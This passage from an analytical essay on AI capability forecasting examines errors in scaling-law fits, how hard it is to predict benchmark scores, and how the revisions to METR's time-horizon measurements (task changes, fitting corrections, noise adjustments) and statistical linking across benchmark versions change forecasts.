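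That effect is real, but it explains little of the disagreement. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's approach and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of the paper's two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
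| Kaplan's approach | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero | 0.602 |
| Lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size | 0.497 |

The last setup kept the learning rate constant after the warmup, so the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasized was not needed to get their result. (Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73.)

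The original problems distorted results most for the smallest models. For example, leaving out the last layer understated compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. An error that shrinks with scale changes the slope of the fitted line, just as an error that grows over time changes the slope of a trend in time horizons. The fit itself would not have revealed the error. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's approach, the line explained 99.9 percent of the variance, and the 95 percent interval for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85, well above 0.50.

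Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team had left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula, using Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary. The two explanations overlap but give different weights to the causes. In both, the error comes from measurements of small models.

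### Errors in the fitting

Hoffmann's law needed correcting too. The team had estimated the exponent in three ways. Two gave 0.50 and 0.49, but fitting the formula above gave 0.454, with an 80% interval of just 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They read each model's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's color. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.513, with an 80% interval about 50 times wider than the original. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

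The cause was that Hoffmann's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the search for the best constants stopped early. It also stopped early each time the team resampled the data to calculate the interval, so the constants barely changed and looked very precise. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a run on 100 billion tokens.

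The faulty constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla's own ratio and the estimates from the other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent extraction from the chart, which gave an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval more than 40 times wider than the published one.

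This revision was pure noise in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense, since nobody had trained any new models. The exponent moved by 0.059, about 60 times the width of the interval originally reported for it. The main conclusion, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, still held because the team had also reached it by two other methods.

### How many small runs a forecast needs

Small models take little compute to train, but they are harder to train well than larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that only 7.9 percent of training configurations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried a set of configurations and kept the best. With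 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Poor tuning adds scatter and also raises the loss of small models more than that of large ones. This makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

Even when runs are well tuned, extrapolating from them is statistically uncertain. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law to several separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. Small models' losses are so far above this minimum that they contain little information about where it is. When the team compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, one design had the lower predicted loss at large scale if both were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, but the other eventually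 did if each had its own. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) proposes showing this uncertainty by finding the range of forecasts among all curves that fit almost as well as the best one.

### Continuing a run that has started

A developer can also extrapolate from the first part of the full run instead of training smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues found that after an initial phase, loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, at a rate that hardly depends on model size, so the early part of the curve roughly predicts the rest. The developer has to account for the learning rate schedule, for the reason Hoffmann and colleagues gave.

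Recent work applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two such runs, one on math problems and one on math and code. The researchers fitted two curves to the test scores from the first 200 steps: one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, and an S-shaped one that levels off. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

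The two curves are nearly the same over the first 200 steps and then separate. The math run stayed closer to the steadily rising curve. The math-and-code run leveled off, so the steadily rising curve overestimated its scores by a growing margin. It was impossible to tell from the early data which curve to use, even to forecast scores at only twice the compute. Scores on individual tests were also more erratic than their average.

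Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for game-playing agents with up to 100 times more compute. The choice of measure mattered here too, since a variant of the Elo rating used in chess was much more predictable than the average game score.

### From loss to test scores

Most people outside a laboratory care about what a model will be able to do rather than its loss, and many forecasts fail when they use loss to predict test scores.

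Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how this problem arises in multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. To score a question, the evaluator finds the probability that the model gives to each listed answer, out of everything it could write, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 100 percent. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the highest probability.

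Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2 percent and three wrong answers 1 percent each, so it gets the point. A larger model gives the correct answer 4 percent but one of the wrong answers 5 percent. It gets no point, even though its loss on the correct answer is 3.2 nats, down from 3.9 for the small model. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which a scaling law for loss doesn't cover.

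Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After the rescaling, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high, and converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further.

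*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that test scores followed loss in a simple, predictable way on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no trend. The pattern also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a predictable trend in another's, although both groups had trained on some of the same data.

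Those results come from two collections of models and from methods that may improve. For example, many forecasts fail because the small models score close to zero, leaving no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving the models hints. In one version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the small model wrote. The researchers varied the strength of the hint, fitted a single S-shaped surface relating scores to compute and hint strength, and used it to forecast a large model's score with no hint.

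They tried this on the Delphi models and GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems. The 10²³ FLOP model scored 25.9 percent, and they forecast this to within 3 percentage points using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10²² FLOP. They also tried the method on several model families and tests, using simpler hints that revealed part of a written solution. Its median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary law.

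These were backtests, which the researchers ran on past data after the large models already existed. The accuracy on Delphi also depended on training several copies of each small model from different random starting points. With only the original copies, the average error across forecasts from different sets of small models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

### Choosing tests that can be predicted

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which tests give useful early scores. They defined two quantities for each test:

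signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models of similar compute

noise = standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints / its average score

If a group of models scores between 30 and 42 percent with an average of 36, the signal is 0.33. If a typical model averages 36 percent over its last checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the noise is 0.017, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. (This noise is variation during training, which is only one source of error in a score.)

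They checked the signal-to-noise ratio against models trained on 25 datasets. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better model at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did. Across tests, the ratio accounted for 63 percent of the variance in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. Noisier tests also tended to have larger errors when they used a scaling law to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters.

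A test's ratio depends on how the test is scored. Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. The table gives the result for the usual score first, then for bits per byte.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error in predicting the 13-billion-parameter model (%) | Decision accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
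| GSM8K (math) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 38.6 → 5.9 | 46.0 → 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 11.9 → 1.9 | 51.0 → 90.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 23.6 → 1.0 | 68.3 → 95.3 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.6 → 27.8 | 59.7 → 61.7 |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 → 31.5 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 77.0 → 83.7 |

With the usual scores, small models' results on the two math tests were about as useful as a coin toss for choosing between datasets. Using bits per byte instead raised decision accuracy on 90 percent of the tests and reduced prediction error on 73 percent, with SQuAD among the exceptions. But part of this gain comes from bits per byte being easier to predict. Forecasting how many problems the large model will solve still requires converting bits per byte into a score, the step that Schaeffer and colleagues found so unreliable.

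Averaging a model's score over its last several checkpoints is a simpler remedy and leaves the test unchanged. Doing this for the small models used to fit the scaling laws reduced prediction error on 20 of the 30 tests.

### Forecasts across companies and years

A forecaster outside the company lacks most of what made the registered forecasts accurate. The constants in a scaling law depend on the training data and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so a law fitted to one company's models does not predict the loss of another's. Models with the same loss may also differ in ability. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their training data is the same, and warn that this no longer holds when the data changes. Competing developers use different data and seldom disclose it.

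Outsiders must estimate the compute used to train many commercial models, and errors in those estimates flatten the fitted line. A scaling law doesn't include dates, so a forecast for a given year requires a separate forecast of how much compute developers will use by then.

Training recipes also improve, and a forecast based on compute alone misses this. Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although both models used the same compute. Such a forecast would have given them the same score. Controlled experiments keep the recipe fixed, so this kind of gap cannot appear, which is one reason their forecasts are so accurate.

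In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate an upper boundary, a score that few models with a given amount of compute exceed. They fitted the boundary to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of six tests, the share of later models below the boundary differed from the intended share by less than 2 percent. Such a boundary gives a forecaster a plausible ceiling, but not the score of any particular model. On math reasoning, the boundary kept rising over the years, so one fitted to the early models would have been too low for later models with the same compute.

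## Measuring the same models again: METR's time horizons

Developers who extrapolate from small training runs can keep the data, recipe and tests the same throughout, but METR has to change its tests because models keep getting too good for its tasks. It has changed the tasks, software and statistics behind its time horizons, and published new figures for models it had already measured. These revisions show how much a measurement of AI capability can change after publication, and how much a trend changes with it.

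### From test results to a trend

For each model, METR has two numbers per task: the task's length in human working time, and the share of attempts in which the model succeeded. It fits a logistic curve to these numbers. In simplified form, the curve that METR describes in its March 2026 note on modeling choices is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed four times out of five:

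80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's March figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β was about 0.6. This makes the curve shallow, with predicted success of 98% on one-minute tasks and still 37% on 30-hour tasks, the longest in METR's task set at the time.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, by maximizing:

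Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts the model passed on a task. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 related tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks. The formula penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. The penalty for a failure is 0.7 if the curve gave the model a 50 percent chance of success, and 6.9 if it gave the model a 99.9 percent chance.

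Running a model several times on the same task adds less information than independent attempts would, because the results tend to agree. An October 2026 reanalysis by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that a model passes every attempt or fails every attempt on 83 percent of tasks. If attempts were independent given the task's length, the figure would be about 60 percent. METR mainly needs more tasks, rather than more runs per task, to narrow its intervals.

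The intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way, recalculates the weights and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the horizons form the interval. If a draw leaves out most of the long tasks that a strong model failed, the model's estimated horizon will be very long, which helps explain why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours.

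Finally, METR fits its trend line to the models that were state of the art when they came out, and uses the same resampling to get an interval for the doubling time.

### Four changes in 2026

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Version 1.1 raises the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and METR retests 14 models | Doubling time since 2023 falls from 165 days to 131; since 2019 it stays at about 196 |
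| March 3, 2026 | METR removes a mistaken penalty from the curve fitting | Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20 percent |
| May 8, 2026 | METR adds Claude Mythos Preview and a warning | Measurements above 16 hours count as unreliable |
| November 20, 2026 | METR adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | New horizons describe a different set of tasks |

The January release contains the most useful evidence because METR published old and new figures side by side. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

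| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

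All but one of these new estimates lie within the old intervals. The estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 is slightly below its old interval. That model was well ahead of the March GPT-4 in version 1.0 but is practically level with it in version 1.1.

METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and its new evaluation software, which comes close to a pure repeat measurement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 122 minutes to 164, and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. The typical change across the five models (the root mean square on a logarithmic scale) was 0.36 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3. For the seven models in the table, where the tasks changed as well as the software, it was 0.60 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. At 131 days per doubling, changes of these sizes would move a forecast based on a single model by about 47 days and 79 days, respectively.

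The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it appears because both trends use the same old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those models are at the early end of the line, where points affect the slope most. The new line also fitted slightly less well.

The release left the long-run growth rate unchanged at about 3.3 times a year. For models released since 2024, it shortened the doubling time from 109 days in version 1.0 to 89 days in version 1.1, which raised the estimated growth rate from about 10 times a year to about 17. A forecaster could easily confuse the long-run and recent rates. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* took the release as confirmation that growth had sped up from about 3.3 times a year to about 10. Most of that apparent jump came from switching to a more recent period, and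 the post's headline figure missed the further increase from the revision.

The March correction had a narrower cause. To fit each model's curve, METR's program multiplied the fit to the data by only 10, subtracted β² as a penalty on steep curves, and maximized the result. The penalty made curves too shallow, which overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that falls too slowly from those successes reaches 50 percent at too long a task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so a curve that rises too slowly from those failures toward the shorter tasks reaches 50 percent at too short a length. METR has since raised the multiplier to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

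By May, the tasks themselves limited what METR could measure. Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, and METR posted its warning with that result. The figure is therefore better read as a sign that the model had nearly reached the test's upper limit than as a point on the trend.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues addressed that limit with harder tasks. Newsroom America reported that gains continued exponentially on some kinds of work, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, so the trend on checkable tasks may be steeper than the trend on work in general.

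### One model under different assumptions

METR's March note examines Claude Opus 4.6 most closely because it was then the strongest model by this measure, and so the closest to the limit of what the task set could measure. It had few failures on long tasks to keep the curve down, so its estimated horizon depended heavily on assumptions.

In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the fit penalizes such failures so heavily that they had flattened the whole curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

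METR tried 11 other ways of turning the results into a curve, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the methods, it left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted the omitted results. The most accurate method used a single value of β for all models. METR's figures imply that this method gives an estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

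Whether the public tasks were included mattered even more. About 15 percent of the tasks were public, including all five in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from leaving out RE-Bench. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on one RE-Bench task and from 25 to 100 percent on another.

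That pattern could suggest that the model had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimization, and the model seems unusually good at that. METR concluded that a handful of tasks can change a time horizon a lot, which is a problem even when every success is legitimate.

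### Correcting for noisy task lengths

METR's standard curve treats each task's length as known exactly, but METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length. When nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR guessed its length, and 80 percent of those guesses fall within a factor of about 4.

At the top of the range, these errors bias measured horizons upward. The tasks that appear longest include a disproportionate number whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the top scorer on a leaderboard has probably been lucky. If Opus 4.6 solves a task that METR estimates at 20 hours but that really takes 10, its horizon comes out too high.

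As a simple check, METR counted every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent. METR then tried SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it.

First, METR estimated how much noise the task lengths already contained. It gave the natural logarithm of each length a variance of 0.78²/n if the length was based on n successful human attempts, and 1.05² if it was guessed. It treated the lengths of the shortest tasks as free of noise because it had timed those tasks differently and they hardly affected the results.

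Second, METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors whose variance was λ times the existing error variance. With a λ of 1, this added as much noise as the data already had. METR made 200 altered datasets at each value of λ and calculated the model's horizon from each.

Third, METR fitted a curve showing how the horizon grew with the added noise:

horizon with added noise = published horizon × e^(cλ)

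The constant c measures how sensitive the model's horizon is to noise. Setting λ to 0 gives the published figure, and setting it to −1 removes all the estimated noise:

corrected horizon = published horizon × e^(−c)

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that c was about 0.45. At that value, doubling the noise would raise the published horizon by 57 percent on average. But at roughly that level of added noise, the effect on the middle 95 percent of individual datasets ranged from none to a 150 percent increase.

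The last step is the weak one because nobody can observe the data with less noise, so METR could check the curve only for positive values of λ. It also had to assume the size and form of the errors, and it could not rule out any correction between 0 and 60 percent. Still, SIMEX brought the estimates from the different curves closer together. The estimate from the version with one β for all models fell by only 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes, which is close to the corrected figure from the standard curve.

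The table compares these estimates for Opus 4.6. The last column shows how much a date forecast based on this model alone would change relative to the March figure, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

| Estimate | 50% horizon | Change in forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| First published, February | about 14.5 hours | 36 days earlier |
| Corrected, March | 11 h 59 min | – |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 h | 54 days later |
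| Same β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 68 days later |
| Corrected for noisy lengths | 7 h 38 min | 85 days later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 97 days later |
| Private tasks, corrected for noisy lengths | 5 h 20 min | 153 days later |

The first row contains the mistake that METR fixed in March, and the third comes from an experiment on altered data, so neither is a serious candidate. The others are defensible. METR found that most of the reasonable variations it tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons. All the estimates in the table still fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it.

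That interval also makes forecast dates uncertain. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at 131 days per doubling, to estimate when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. The March estimate of 12 hours gives June 2027, the lower end of the interval gives November 2027, and the upper end gives August 2026. These dates span almost 16 months, even without any uncertainty in the doubling time. A line fitted to many models would narrow this range if the errors in their estimates were not all of the same kind.

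METR's corrections mostly lower the horizon, but one outside analysis found an error that makes it too low. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If slower people tend to run out of time or give up, the people who finish are faster than average, and METR's figure understates the length of the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so a 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. The lowest row of the table therefore shouldn't be taken as the true value.

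### Is the slope more reliable than the level?

METR and several of its critics agree that the horizons are uncertain, and many of them consider the growth rate much more reliable. Examined section by section, the data support this view for some errors but not others.

It holds best for errors in human working times. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed lengths, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were far less stable. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about 158 days at METR's rate. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent.

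ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. Recent models' horizons would then be too low compared with those of older models, and true growth would be faster than METR's trend. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler asked METR to provide.

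The slope looks less reliable when the tasks change. In version 1.0, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, so the new estimate of 131 days barely falls inside it. METR points out that this interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their estimates should differ by less than that.

By a rough calculation, if the estimates were independent, they would differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible given the overlap, they would differ by about 2.6 standard errors, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. The new tasks probably changed the slope, as METR believes, though the two trends also used somewhat different sets of models.

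The noise correction doesn't affect all models equally either. According to METR, noisy task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for them lowers only the most recent part of the trend. Over a long period, this changes the doubling time modestly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. If the horizon reached 12 hours by February 2026, it doubled every 142 days on average. If it reached 7 hours 38 minutes instead, it doubled every 156 days.

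Over a short period, the same kind of revision can remove an apparent change in the rate of progress. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 60 days. If it has the private-task horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time is 146 days, assuming that Opus 4.5 stays at about 5 hours. Lee was right to say in April that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

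Tests on unrelated tasks give better evidence than a second version of the same set. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of less than three months on SWE-bench Verified, based on other people's estimates of task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to science questions, math contests, competitive programming and other fields. In software and reasoning, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

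These results support the claim that growth is exponential in many fields, but they don't support any particular rate. Among the software and reasoning rates, ten doublings take 20 months at the fastest and 60 months at the slowest. A forecaster can't assume that METR's 131-day doubling time applies to a different kind of work just because progress there is also exponential.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that in their model could never fall. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group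 from the other four.

The study's two new models scored better than METR's best existing curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were nearly the same. The method does not use release dates, and the study does not dispute that growth has been exponential.

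The same analysis also gave each AI model an ability score that was not converted into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than the new, supposedly better time horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore track ability well but give the wrong number of minutes for some models.

This makes the trend more credible to a forecaster, but its conversion into hours less credible. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's limit of 30 hours should follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult than day-long ones, a small improvement in ability could take horizons from a day to a week, but if they are much more difficult, horizons could stall. A forecast of when models will handle month-long tasks depends on this relationship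 beyond 30 hours, which METR's older data don't cover.

The shape of a trend can remain uncertain even when past data are well measured. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the data fit more than one path of growth. He also calculated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones reduce the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own checks generally suggested that the 80% horizons were too short. The two analyses treat variation in difficulty differently, so the 80% figures deserve particular caution. Moss estimated that his correction would change timelines by no more than about a year, because it shifts the trend's level but not its slope.

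### Critics of the measure

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued in January 2026 that the measure gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or transform the economy. He objected that the tasks were artificial and that the people timed doing them were what he called an extremely small and biased sample. METR had already listed many of the differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A program can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require using a limited resource sparingly or carry a penalty for a single mistake.

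The objection to the sample is a strong reason to doubt the level of the time horizons but a weaker reason to doubt their growth rate. If the professionals were unusually fast, all tasks would look too short, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 suggests roughly by how much. The growth rate would be distorted only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. METR also concedes that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it hires lack the background of someone who does the job every day.

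The objection to the tasks is harder to answer. METR replies that similar exponential trends appear in other fields, and that even a large error in the level of the time horizon moves arrival dates by a limited amount. Both replies are reasonable, but most of those fields also use tasks whose answers are easy to check. The weak results on judgment in the November update suggest that Witkin was right to doubt that success on such tasks carries over to all work.

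Another complaint is that few tasks determine the result. The pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the best models of 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. If a model usually passes or usually fails a given task, 14 tasks give a success rate with a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, and a single task changes the rate by 7 points. The topics were also public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

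One commenter replied that the case for exponential growth never rested on those tasks alone, because six years of earlier models and the trends in other datasets also supported it. That is a fair defense of the long-run trend, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether the newest model is ahead of that trend, which the RE-Bench results left open for Opus 4.6.

METR also does not measure every important model. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Its results may therefore lack some of the data points needed to settle a question about recent growth.

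*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on how often their AI succeeds at real tasks inside the companies. The AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

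Naam's comparison does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The long horizons are extrapolations rather than METR measurements, and they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Part of the gap may also arise because METR times outsiders it hires. A specialist working on familiar code can finish much faster, by as much as a factor of 10 according to estimates that Naam cites.

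If the gap were constant, it would be a little more than five doublings and would delay a forecast based on METR's trend by almost two years. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October 2026. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's rate, so this is weak evidence about long-run growth. But if the slower rate continued, the delay would lengthen with every doubling, and no correction to METR's measurements would remove it.

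## Joining old and new tests on one scale

Most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months, so a trend that covers a longer period has to combine scores from several tests. Forecasters must put those scores on a common scale, which is called linking. METR faced this problem when it changed its tasks in January 2026. A faulty link can make progress seem to speed up or slow down when only the test has changed.

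### Fitting a link

The simplest method uses models that took both tests. The analyst plots each model's new score against its old one and fits a line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + ε

Here g is the scale used for the scores, such as a logarithm, α is a constant, β is the slope and ε is random error. If the slope is 1, the new test shifts every score by the same amount on that scale, so the gaps between models and the steepness of the trend stay the same. If the slope is 1.5, every gap and the measured rate of progress grow by half, even though the models are the same.

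In his August 2026 audit of 62 AI systems, Costa fitted such a line to the seven that had time horizons under both versions of METR's measure. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A model one doubling ahead of another under version 1.0 was therefore about 1.2 doublings ahead under version 1.1. Dividing the old post-2023 doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131, though the ends of the interval would give 162 and 119 days. Most of the revision therefore seems to come from the scale being stretched.

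Costa estimated the slope from only seven models, and leaving out one at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The same regression on the seven models tabulated in the previous section gives about 1.26.

Costa used ordinary regression, which treats the old scores as exact, so random error in them makes the fitted line too flat. If the old horizons have a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings, as in the previous section's table, and a standard error of half a doubling, the corrected slope would be about 1.28 with unrelated errors in the two versions and about 1.22 with identical errors. The versions share most of their tasks, so the true slope is probably between these values, slightly above Costa's estimate. Costa says that a method allowing for errors in both scores, such as Deming regression, would be better if both versions had comparable error estimates.

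### The choice of scale

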